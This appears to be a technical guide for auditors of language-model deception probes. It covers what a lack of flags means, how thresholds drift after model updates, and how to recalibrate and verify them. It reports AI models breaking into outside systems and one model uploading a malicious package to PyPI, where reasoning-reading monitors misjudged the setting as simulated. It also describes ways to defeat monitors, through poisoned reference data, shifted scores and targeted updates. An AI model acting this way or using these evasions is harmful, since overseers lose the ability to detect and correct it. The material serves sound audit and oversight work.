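Suppose an auditor learns that a probe flagged none of a model's 100 responses, and that five of the responses were in fact deceptive. If the five scores are independent, the chance that the probe missed all of them is:

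chance of missing all five = (1 − recall)⁵

The table applies this to four thresholds from the earlier examples. The last column gives the number of lies needed for the probe to have at least a 95% chance of flagging one.

| Threshold | Recall | Chance that none of five lies is flagged | Lies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% budget, ordinary chat | 64% | 0.6% | 3 |
| 1% budget, ordinary chat | 37% | 10% | 7 |
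| 0.1% budget, ordinary chat | 14% | 47% | 20 |
| 1% budget, harder honest responses | 9% | 62% | 32 |

The second and last rows have the same nominal budget. Seven lies are enough for a 95% chance of at least one flag in the second row, but in the last row all seven would go unflagged about half the time.

If the lies are similar, their scores are likely to be similar too, and the chance of missing them all is higher. In the extreme case, five copies of one lie all get the same score, so the chance of missing all five is the same as the chance of missing one, which is 63% at a recall of 37% and 91% at a recall of 9%. Asking the model one question five times may therefore provide little more evidence than asking it once.

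An auditor who finds no flags has to compare that result with what an honest model would produce. At the 1% threshold set on ordinary chat, a wholly honest model has a 37% chance of producing no flags in 100 responses. A model that lies in five of them has a 4% chance, so the result is about ten times as likely from the honest model. At the threshold in the last row, the honest model's chance is 96% and the lying model's is 60%, so the result is only 1.6 times as likely from the honest model and should hardly change the auditor's opinion.

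If a probe flags nothing in a large sample, the threshold is a likely reason. A probe with a true false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 100 of 10,000 honest responses. If a developer reports none, either the threshold is stricter than claimed or the probe did not score those responses. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* gives a small example from an earlier evaluation with familiar kinds of request, in which the stricter threshold produced no alerts on the test replies and missed all 13 cases it should have caught.

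A report should therefore give a bound instead of a zero. *Agentic Commerce Bench* does this for false positives. One of its detectors flagged none of 80 legitimate pieces of reasoning, and the researchers report a false-positive rate of at most 3.8% with 95% confidence. This comes from the rule of three, under which the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases. For lies, the limit also depends on recall:

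largest plausible share of deceptive responses ≈ 3 / (number of responses × recall)

If none of 100 responses is flagged, this rule implies that the share of lies could be as high as about 8% at a recall of 37%, or 33% at a recall of 9%. These limits are slightly higher than the table's figures because the rule is an approximation. If nobody has measured recall on similar lies, we can't use the absence of flags to put an upper limit on that share.

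The calculation also assumes that the detector examined every response. After its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had not covered, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. An auditor who had received only the first result would have been falsely reassured, just as if a probe threshold had hidden the fourth incident, although the cause here was missing transcripts.

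A count of zero flags can also mean that the detector was switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such case, which Anthropic disclosed itself. The filters would have flagged none of those conversations, whatever they contained. An auditor should therefore compare the number of responses the probe scored with the number the model produced.

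A monitor may not flag a serious incident even when it processes the right transcript. Anthropic tested new monitors on the case in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic also reports that its live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in such incidents.

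Outsiders need the underlying records to check such claims. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar objected to Anthropic's assurance that its production safeguards would have prevented the first three incidents, calling it an assertion that "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withholds the logs. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give METR wide access to others. For a probe, the equivalent records would be the scores of the unflagged responses.

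### The nearest documented cases

There is no known case of a developer hiding a deception probe's detections through its choice of threshold. This is weak reassurance, because outsiders rarely receive the scores below a threshold, so few people outside the developer could notice that detections were missing.

The closest parallel is Meta's handling of advertising fraud, which Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described in November 2025 from internal company documents (the article is included in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta's automated systems estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and the company banned an advertiser only if the estimate was at least 95%. It charged other suspected fraudsters more to advertise. If the estimates were accurate, a 95% threshold makes sense only when banning an honest advertiser is at least 19 times as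 bad as leaving a fraudulent one in place (0.95 / 0.05).

Revenue appears to have influenced enforcement. According to one document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's total revenue in the first half of 2025. According to another, a small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. A count of bans alone would have missed most of what the warning systems had detected.

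Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman said that the documents gave a selective view, that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit, and that the company fights fraud aggressively. The article shows that Meta considered lost revenue when deciding how to act on its own detections, but it does not show that Meta chose the 95% threshold to mislead outsiders. The case also does not involve a probe or an audit.

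The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the security company Evolv Technologies falsely advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. The allegations concern marketing rather than hidden detections, but they illustrate why an auditor should ask for recall and the false-positive rate at the same setting. Otherwise, a company could report its recall from a sensitive setting and its false-positive rate from a strict one, even though no customer could get both at once.

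## What happens to a threshold when the model changes

A developer may release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) during an audit, a few weeks after the two parties have agreed a threshold and the auditor has tested the previous checkpoint. Keeping the old probe and threshold saves work. Retraining a probe means collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting the classifier again, as Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. An auditor who wants to know whether the new checkpoint lies more than the old one also has a reason to use the same probe and threshold on both.

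A threshold is a cutoff on a probe's scores, and changing the model's weights changes the activations, and therefore the scores, for the same text. An auditor who registered a threshold of 2.33 before testing the old checkpoint has committed to a 1% false-positive rate for that checkpoint only.

### The same ranking with different flags

Suppose an update raises or lowers every score in the worked example by the same amount, and the auditor keeps the threshold at 2.33.

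| Change in every score | AUROC | Honest responses flagged | Lies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.92 | 0.04% | 9% |
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 20% |
| None | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| +0.5 | 0.92 | 3.4% | 57% |
| +1 | 0.92 | 9% | 75% |

The AUROC stays the same because every lie that outscored an honest response still does. If the update multiplies every score by 1.3, the scores again keep the same order, but the probe flags 3.7% of honest responses and 58% of lies.

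An auditor who still assumes a 1% false-positive rate and 37% recall can overestimate or underestimate the share of deceptive responses. If scores rise by 0.5 and the new checkpoint never lies, the probe flags 3.4% of its responses, and the earlier formula gives a deceptive share of about 7%. If scores fall by 0.5 and the new checkpoint lies in 5% of its responses, the probe flags 1.2%, and the formula gives less than 1%.

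When a model changes, a linear probe's score for a text changes by w · Δx, where w is the probe's weight vector and Δx is the change in the text's activations. Changes at right angles to w don't affect the score, so a model can change a great deal without affecting the probe. Tsatsos took probes for harmful prompts from four base models (models with only their initial training) and applied them unchanged to eight successors. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a test set that pairs harmless prompts containing alarming words with harmful ones.

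In fine-tuning experiments by Shire and Kim, safety training shifted the average benign activation in a direction within four degrees of perpendicular to the probe direction w. The shift was so large that even its small component along w pushed many benign prompts over the threshold.

### Measured drift across model releases

Shire and Kim's main experiment covers 16 public updates of open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. In each case, they trained a probe for harmful prompts on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of benign prompts, and then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the new model. They averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

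The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by at least half in one. These are six of the 18:

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Recall, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base model to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base model to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
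| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last step of fine-tuning | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat model, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives a 17.4-fold increase because Shire and Kim averaged the ratio over the 1,000 divisions instead of dividing one average rate by the other.) The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other case had a larger change in either direction. Harmless prompts that sound alarming were wrongly flagged more often than average. At one middle layer, the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the Mistral probe flagged rose from 5.3% to 48%.

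Recall rose in all ten cases where false positives doubled, so those updates wasted reviewers' time without losing detections. The change in the last row is more dangerous for an audit, because the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before and flagged about one-eighteenth as many benign ones. Someone who saw only the number of flags could easily conclude that users had started behaving better.

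Eight of the ten doublings come from the first phase of the study, in which the old model was always a base model. Auditors of commercial products would rarely face that kind of update. The second phase includes four updates from one released chat model to its next version, which are closer to what auditors would see. One is the Mistral update in the last row. Another more than doubled the false-positive rate, and the remaining two changed it by less than 20%. Four late steps in fine-tuning multiplied the rate by between 0.78 and 1.06. The two phases also differ in their data and in how the models received the prompts, so the figures do not prove that later updates are safer.

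Even the direction of the drift can depend on which positions in the text the probe uses. Updating the Llama 3 chat model to Llama 3.1 more than doubled the false-positive rate when the probe averaged over the user's message. When Shire and Kim used a probe on only the last position of the prompt, the same update cut the rate by at least half. They also reselected the layer for that variant, so the position may not fully explain the difference.

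A looser false-positive budget helps a little. At 5%, the false-positive rate at least doubled in five cases instead of ten, and fell by at least half in the same one case as before. When Shire and Kim ran one unchanged model on two types of graphics processor, the rate differed by no more than 0.3% of its value at any layer, so an auditor who finds a doubled rate probably can't attribute it to the hardware.

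These probes all detect harmful prompts. A deception probe is applied to the model's own answers, which an update also changes, so its threshold could well drift more.

### Estimating the new false-positive rate

An old probe can pass an AUROC check on a new model and still have a high false-positive rate. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) treats a probe as stale if its AUROC has dropped by at least 0.05 or fallen below 0.70. None of Shire and Kim's 18 cases is stale by that standard, not even the one with a false-positive rate of 15%.

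Shire and Kim propose a different check, which needs only the benign prompts that originally set the threshold T:

1. Take the scores of those prompts on the old model and compute their mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.
2. Run the same prompts through the new model with the probe unchanged, and compute the new mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁.
3. Treat both sets of scores as normally distributed and compare the shares that would lie above T:

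G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

4. Raise an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Shire and Kim average G over five copies of the probe, each trained on a different part of the data. In the worked example, μ₀ is 0, σ₀ is 1 and T is 2.33. If the benign scores on the new model have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.1, the estimated false-positive rate is 4.0%, so G is 4 and the check raises an alarm.

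The researchers tested the check on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-positive rate on separate benign prompts had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's two AUROC limits | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored benign prompts above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
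| General test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting works about as well as the formula, is easier to explain, and assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution. The formula's advantage is that every stored prompt contributes to the mean and standard deviation, whereas the count depends on the few scores near the threshold. An auditor can compute both from the same file. The general test is less useful because it flags almost half of the harmless updates.

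The formula works because changes in the mean and standard deviation of benign scores capture most of an update's effect on them. Before scoring the second phase, Shire and Kim registered a prediction that these two changes would account for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. This held in 57 of 63 combinations, compared with 46 when they assumed only a uniform shift. In the 22 combinations where the rate had moved substantially, it held in 17, compared with nine for the uniform shift. The uniform shift therefore helps explain why AUROC misses the problem, but a real update usually changes the spread of the scores as well.

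The check missed about two thirds of the damaged layers in the Qwen 2.5 chat model, though few layers were damaged. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a constant to every score, and the check caught 95% of the damage but cleared only 57% of the undamaged combinations.

Measures of how similar the two models are did no better than AUROC. A standard measure of activation similarity between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, even though the false-positive rate tripled. Tsatsos found that the angle between two models' safety directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked.

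### Fine-tuning and compression

Duan's study covers smaller changes that developers and their customers make routinely. It tests four kinds of probe, each at six layers, on two open-weight models under twelve modifications. Some modifications quantise the model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it costs less to run. Others fine-tune it with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

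| Modification | Probes whose AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Probes whose AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

The damage also depended on what the probe was built to detect. Across all modifications, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of probes for personal information, 36% of probes for harmful prompts and 8% of probes that separate prompts a model should refuse from harmless lookalikes. None of the four kinds detects deception. But in a comparison of only 12 cases, probes that read the model's response lost 0.08 of AUROC after an update, against 0.03 for probes that read the prompt. Deception probes read responses, so they may also be more vulnerable to updates.

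Duan's results look worse than those of Shire and Kim, who found that AUROC hardly changed. In LoRA experiments, the median change was about −0.009 for Shire and Kim and −0.037 for Duan. Shire and Kim don't explain the difference. The choice of layer may account for part of it, since Duan pools six fixed layers while Shire and Kim report the layer that worked best on the old model. At other layers, they too saw AUROC fall, by as much as 0.11.

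The two studies also measure different losses. Shire and Kim mostly measure losses that a new threshold can repair. Duan reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate on the updated model, and median recall for harmful-prompt probes fell by ten percentage points. A new threshold would presumably not recover that loss, because the comparison already holds the false-positive rate at 1%.

Shire and Kim found that safety training raised the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold much more than general training did. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B for 25 steps, once on ordinary instructions and once on data meant to make the model safer. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 1.6 times its target after the ordinary training and 21 times after the safety training. They ran each experiment once, and longer training did not make the problem worse. Developers may well respond to a bad audit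 with more safety training. If the pattern holds for deception probes, that training would make the auditor's original threshold unreliable when the model is audited again.

Tsatsos found a similar pattern with another common change, distillation, in which developers fine-tune a base model on reasoning written by a stronger one. The probes' AUROC held up. But at their default threshold, which Tsatsos had not set for any particular false-positive rate, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Tsatsos concludes that the probes can be reused but the thresholds need recalibrating.

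Quantisation seems to be the mildest change. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) found that quantising a Llama model changed a different activation-based measure by at most 4.4%. Other forms of compression may be riskier. Shire and Kim describe an unpublished study in which pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, made a probe flag less often at a fixed threshold.

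Some changes ruin the ranking as well as the threshold. In Sahoo, Jain and colleagues' *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), simulated drift reduced a safety classifier's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. An AUROC of 0.50 is no better than guessing, so changing the threshold would not have fixed the classifier. The drift was artificial, however, and none of the released updates in Shire and Kim's main experiment had a similar effect.

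A more ambitious approach is to build probes that depend less on one model's activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each text by how its activations relate to those of a fixed set of reference texts. Probes built this way kept more of their performance after model updates than standard probes did, though transfer between models sometimes failed. Even if a probe still ranks texts well after an update, its scores may shift, so an auditor would still have to check the false-positive rate at the existing threshold.

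### Resetting the threshold

The simplest repair is to apply the quantile rule again. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through each new model and set a new 1% threshold from the prompts' scores, without changing the probe. In the nine cases of the first phase, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. With fresh benign prompts from the same source, it was between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target.

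Resetting the threshold does not restore the old recall. For the Mistral update in the first row of the earlier table, recall rose from 39.6% on the old model to 79.1% on the new one with the old threshold, then fell to 35.1% after the reset. The increase came entirely from the looser operating point. At an equal false-positive rate, the probe was slightly worse than before.

The stored prompts must also resemble the material under audit, for the reasons given in the section on benign data. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of two other model families in which resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the benign inputs came from the population first used to validate it.

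Adjusting the threshold until the probe flags the same share of live traffic as before avoids the need for a benign set, but it works only while the mix of traffic stays the same. In Shire and Kim's simulation, when harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, the false-positive rate fell to less than a third of its target and recall was between 21% and 32%. When harmful prompts rose to 25%, recall was 4% to 7%. The method has the same flaw as the top-1% rule, because it raises the threshold when bad behaviour increases instead of letting the probe flag more traffic.

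Duan's preferred repair changes the activations instead of the threshold. It learns a mapping from the new model's activations back to the old model's, using unlabelled texts that both have processed, and then applies the old probe. By Duan's AUROC criteria, this repaired all 111 stale probes tested. The repair is less dependable for preserving thresholds. Shire and Kim tried two versions of the mapping on 27 updates and fine-tunes, keeping the old threshold. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one version and in 13 with the other. An auditor offered a probe repaired this way should therefore still count how many benign responses it flags.

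These repairs need no new labels for a misuse probe, because a harmless prompt remains harmless whichever model processes it. A deception probe does need new labels, because the new checkpoint may answer an old question differently, perhaps dishonestly. Replaying the old model's honest answers through the new checkpoint shows how far the scale has moved on identical text, but those are not the answers the new checkpoint would give. To set a threshold for the new checkpoint's own answers, the auditor needs to collect new answers and check their labels.

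### Who supplies the reference data

Whoever controls the benign data used in a reset controls the new threshold. Shire and Kim found that when an attacker filled just 1% of the reference set with deliberately chosen harmful prompts, the new threshold missed almost every harmful prompt in all nine cases. As with mislabelled lies in a benign set, a few very high scores had pushed the threshold up, though accidental contamination usually does much less damage.

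The contamination changes neither the probe nor the model, so it does not show up in the AUROC. Counting false positives on a second, clean set can reveal it.

In an audit, the developer should not be the only source of the data used to reset the threshold, and should not be able to edit the data afterwards. The developer has to run the texts through its model, but the auditor can choose them, and both sides can record a hash of the set before the model is updated. The hash also protects the developer, because the auditor cannot change the set unnoticed. If only the developer has suitable traffic, the auditor can draw a random sample from it and have people check the labels without seeing the probe's scores.

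Clean benign data still cannot reveal everything an update does. Shire and Kim built updates designed to lower the scores of only one category of harmful prompt. For one of the three categories tested, detection fell by at least ten percentage points in three of five attempts, without triggering either the AUROC limits or the estimated-rate check. A small set of labelled harmful prompts, held back from whoever produced the update, detected the drop in all three attempts. Shire and Kim devised that test after seeing the attack succeed, and nobody has yet tried to evade it.

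## How an auditor can recalibrate a threshold set by someone else

Shire and Kim could reset their thresholds easily because they held the model, the probe and the benign prompts. An auditor usually inherits a threshold that the developer chose, for a probe that runs on the developer's machines. To recalibrate it, the auditor keeps the probe and chooses a new threshold from fresh benign scores, in this order:

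1. Find out how the developer computes a score, and whether the threshold applies to tokens or to whole responses.
2. Measure the realised false-positive rate at the inherited threshold.
3. Choose the benign data and the false-positive budget for the new threshold.
4. Set the new threshold on one half of the benign scores and check it on the other half.
5. Apply the new threshold to the audited cases.
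6. Report both operating points and every case whose verdict changed.

### Testing the inherited threshold

The auditor first needs the scoring rule, because a threshold means little without it. The rule specifies which tokens the probe reads, how it combines their scores, and whether a score equal to the threshold counts as a flag. As a quick check, the auditor can count how many of the developer's own benign responses reach the threshold. With 1,000 responses and a 1% budget, the count should be exactly ten, unless scores tie. This check would also expose the pooled-token error that Cooney and colleagues found.

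Next, the auditor applies the threshold to benign responses that the developer did not use. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate should flag about 20 of 2,000 such responses. Suppose it flags three, a rate of 0.15% (95% confidence interval 0.03% to 0.44%). If the true rate were 1%, a count this low would occur about three times in a million, so the threshold is stricter than declared for these responses.

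Sampling error in the developer's benign scores could explain some of the shortfall. If the developer set the threshold at the tenth highest of 1,000 benign scores from the same source as the auditor's, the auditor would see three or fewer flags in only about one in 600 audits. If the developer used the second highest of 200 scores, that would happen in about 7% of audits. The auditor should therefore ask how many benign responses the developer used before drawing strong conclusions from a low count. Even a clear shortfall does not show that the developer misreported anything, because the developer's benign responses may have scored higher than the auditor's.

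The count can also be too high. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), which concerns harmful requests rather than deception, set thresholds for several monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 WildChat messages. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations. If a threshold is set on 10,000 independent scores, sampling error will usually leave the true rate between 0.8% and 1.2%, so the two collections must differ.

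### Setting and checking the new threshold

The benign data should match the audited setting (discussed in the section on benign data) and be cleaned. For the WildChat set, the researchers removed conversations marked as toxic, very long messages, exact duplicates, and exact or near matches to the probes' training data. Tehabsim and colleagues also removed overlaps between the prompts used to set a threshold and those used to test it. A response that appears in both halves would make the check in step 4 too easy to pass.

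The auditor should fix the data, the split and the budget before seeing any new scores. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) audited activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They similarly froze their pass criteria, data splits and stopping rules before looking at the corresponding outputs, and kept every failed or superseded run. When a later analysis changed how they interpreted one comparison, they left the original verdict in place. An auditor can likewise keep the result at the inherited threshold and report the recalibrated result alongside it.

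With 2,000 benign scores, the auditor draws 1,000 at random and sets the new threshold at the tenth highest of those. If scores tie, Shire and Kim use the lowest score that at most 1% of the benign responses reach. If more than 1% of the benign responses share the highest score, the threshold is infinite and the probe flags nothing. The auditor should then report that no finite threshold on these scores meets the 1% budget.

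The auditor then tests the new threshold on the other 1,000 scores. It should flag about ten of them, but both halves vary by chance, so any count from 3 to 20 is unremarkable. A count far outside that range suggests a coding mistake or a split that was not random. This test can't detect a difference between the benign data and the audited cases, because both halves come from the same source. If the test fails, the auditor should find the cause and test again on fresh data. If the auditor instead adjusted the threshold until it flagged ten scores in the second half, that half could no longer serve as a test.

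An auditor can also repeat the split many times to see how much the results depend on which examples land in each part. In the Mistral update where Shire and Kim found a 17-fold rise in false positives, the middle 95% of their 1,000 splits gave increases from 10-fold to 33-fold. The final verdicts should still come from the split that the auditor fixed in advance.

### How many benign scores are enough

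Suppose the threshold is the r-th highest of n independent benign scores. If ties are negligible, the true false-positive rate follows a beta distribution, whatever the shape of the scores:

true false-positive rate ~ Beta(r, n − r + 1)

When the threshold is the tenth highest of 1,000 scores, the true rate averages 1.0% and lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% with 95% probability. The quantile rule therefore meets its 1% budget on average, but any single threshold has a 46% chance of exceeding it.

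In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated this with the same two normal distributions as the worked example. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 benign scores, and set a threshold on each for a 5% false-positive rate. Only about half of the thresholds had a true rate of at most 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the false-positive rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

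Their remedy is to move the threshold up until the chance of exceeding the budget is small. The true rate exceeds α when fewer than r of the n scores come from the top α of the benign population. The chance of that is:

chance of exceeding α = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to r − 1

The auditor chooses an acceptable chance δ, such as 5%, and takes the largest r that keeps the sum at or below δ. Even with r = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest benign score, the sum is (1 − α)ⁿ. The smallest usable sample is therefore:

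n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

To be 95% sure that the false-positive rate is at most 1%, the auditor needs at least 299 benign scores. A 5% limit requires at least 59, and a 0.1% limit at least 2,995. With fewer scores, even setting the threshold at the highest one cannot give the guarantee, so no lower threshold can either. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), a follow-up on sample sizes, makes the same point.

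The table shows the threshold's position for a 1% budget and 95% confidence. The last column gives the worked example's recall at the average false-positive rate.

| Benign scores | Position of the threshold | Average true false-positive rate | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest | 0.33% | 24% |
| 500 | 2nd highest | 0.40% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 13th highest | 0.65% | 31% |
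| 5,000 | 39th highest | 0.78% | 34% |

A threshold set with the minimum of 299 is erratic because it depends on a single score. In the worked example, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 40%.

Whether the guarantee is worth the lost recall depends on the purpose of the audit. With 1,000 benign scores, it lowers recall from about 37% to about 28%. Without it, the false-positive rate might be 1.7%, which would add seven false flags per 1,000 honest responses, or three and a half hours of reading. If reviewers will read every flag, the ordinary quantile rule seems better, provided the report gives the interval. The stricter rule suits an audit in which the parties have agreed to a 1% limit. Shire and Kim used the ordinary rule for their resets and note that it lacks this guarantee.

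An auditor can use the rule to protect recall instead. Tong and colleagues apply it to whichever error matters more, such as missing a cancer. With 59 independent labelled lies, an auditor could set the threshold at the lowest of their scores and be 95% confident of catching at least 95% of similar lies. In the worked example, that threshold would typically flag more than half of honest responses, so the approach is practical only with a much better probe.

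These results rest on several assumptions:

- **The benign scores are independent of the probe's training.** Tong and colleagues reserve half of the benign data for setting the threshold. An auditor who inherits a finished probe can use all of its own data, as long as the developer did not train on them.
- **The scores are independent of each other.** Suppose 1,000 responses consist of ten answers to each of 100 questions. If flags on answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the sample is worth only about 180 independent responses (1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)), which is below the minimum of 299.
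- **The benign data match the honest responses in the audit.** Tong and colleagues assume that all benign cases come from one distribution. More data from the wrong source only measure the wrong rate more precisely, as the 10,000 WildChat messages showed.
- **Ties are rare.** When many benign responses share a score, the guarantee holds only if the probe flags scores strictly above the threshold.

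An auditor should do this arithmetic before collecting data. Luo and colleagues first compared their steering vector with 100 random alternatives in each of three groups, then realised that no result could have passed, because the smallest possible p-value was about 0.03 and the criterion was 0.01. They used 320 alternatives in each group for the main audit. Similarly, 200 benign responses are too few to give an auditor 95% confidence in a 1% limit, whatever the result.

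### Reporting both operating points

Suppose the inherited threshold in the first check was 2.97 and the auditor's new one is 2.36. The probe has also scored 1,000 audited responses. The report could present the results like this:

| | Inherited threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.97 | 2.36 |
| Benign responses flagged | 3 of 2,000 | 9 of 1,000 (second half) |
| Realised false-positive rate, with 95% interval | 0.15% (0.03% to 0.44%) | 0.9% (0.4% to 1.7%) |
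| Audited responses flagged | 6 of 1,000 | 21 of 1,000 |
| Verdicts changed | | 15 new flags, none removed |

The inherited threshold can be evaluated on all 2,000 benign responses because the auditor did not use any of them to choose it. If the auditor has responses labelled as lies, the table should also include recall at each threshold.

Lowering a threshold can only add flags, and raising it can only remove them. If any verdict changes in the other direction, something besides the threshold must have changed, such as the scoring unit or the model version. The auditor should list all 15 new flags and have people read the flagged responses, which takes about eight hours at half an hour each. If the audited responses resemble the benign ones, about nine or ten of the 21 flags would be false, so a new flag is a reason to investigate, not a finding of deception.

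Recalibrating a threshold can also lower a probe's detection rate. The thresholds that flagged 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat messages. In one test with 344 requests that the monitors were meant to catch, the linear probe caught 74 at the WildChat threshold and 18 at the higher LMSYS threshold.

### What each level of access permits

How much of this procedure an auditor can carry out depends on which of the four levels of access it has. An auditor with only the probe's flags can measure the false-positive rate at the inherited threshold if the flags cover responses known to be benign. An auditor with the scores can recalibrate the threshold on the developer's benign data, or on its own benign data if it can submit inputs. To recompute the scores independently, an auditor needs the model's weights, the probe's coefficients and the scoring code.

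Flags show the auditor how the probe performs at only one threshold, but the developer can let the auditor test others without handing over scores. The auditor could name a threshold, learn how many benign responses reach it, and use that count to choose the next one. If scores run from 0 to 1, ten rounds of halving the interval locate the threshold that flags 1% of benign responses to within about 0.001. The developer then applies that threshold to the audited cases and returns the flags. The process is slow, and the auditor still can't tell how close the unflagged cases came to the threshold.

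The auditor can use rescaled scores, because any strictly increasing rescaling, such as the logistic function in the Gemini probes, preserves their order. Every flag stays the same once the auditor sets the threshold on the new scale. The developer must rescale benign and audited scores in the same way, after combining the token scores for each response. Suppose one response has token scores of 4 and 0, and another has 1.8 and 1.8. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.8. If the developer applies the logistic function to each token score before averaging, the first response scores 0.74 and the second 0.86, which reverses the order.

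Clipping destroys information the auditor needs. If the developer reports every score above 2 as exactly 2, about 23 of 1,000 benign responses in the worked example share the highest value. The auditor can either flag every response with that value, for a false-positive rate of 2.3% and recall of 50%, or flag nothing, so no threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

Coarse rounding has a similar effect. With scores rounded to whole numbers, a threshold of 3 gives a false-positive rate of 0.6% and recall of 31%. The next threshold down, 2, gives a false-positive rate of 6.7% and recall of 69%. Rounding to one decimal place does little harm here, because the available false-positive rates near the budget are 0.9% and 1.2%. A developer who fears that outsiders could reconstruct the probe might therefore offer scores rounded to one decimal place as a partial safeguard.

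### Checking the scores without the weights

An auditor without the weights has to rely on scores the developer computed. A dishonest developer could add 0.5 to every benign score and leave the audited scores unchanged. In the worked example, this would raise the new 1% threshold from 2.33 to 2.83 and cut recall from 37% to 20%. The auditor's check on the second half of the benign data would still pass, because the developer shifted both halves.

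The auditor can make this harder by mixing the benign and audited responses in one unlabelled file, so the developer does not know which scores to change. The developer may still recognise some audited responses from their content, so the auditor can also put the same responses in two separate batches, one that looks like controls and one that looks like test cases. A difference of 0.5 between the scores of identical responses would expose the shift, unless the developer recognised the copies.

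For a deception probe, the auditor has to supply both the question and the answer, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Even identical text may get slightly different scores. When Shire and Kim compared two graphics processors, the activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers. The auditor should therefore agree on a small tolerance beforehand instead of requiring identical scores.

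The auditor can design inputs to test the scoring rule. If the developer provides token scores and says that the probe averages them, the auditor can compute the average to check this. Most language models process text from left to right, so text added at the end can't affect the activations of earlier tokens. The scores of a response's first 50 tokens should therefore stay the same, apart from rounding, when the auditor appends another sentence.

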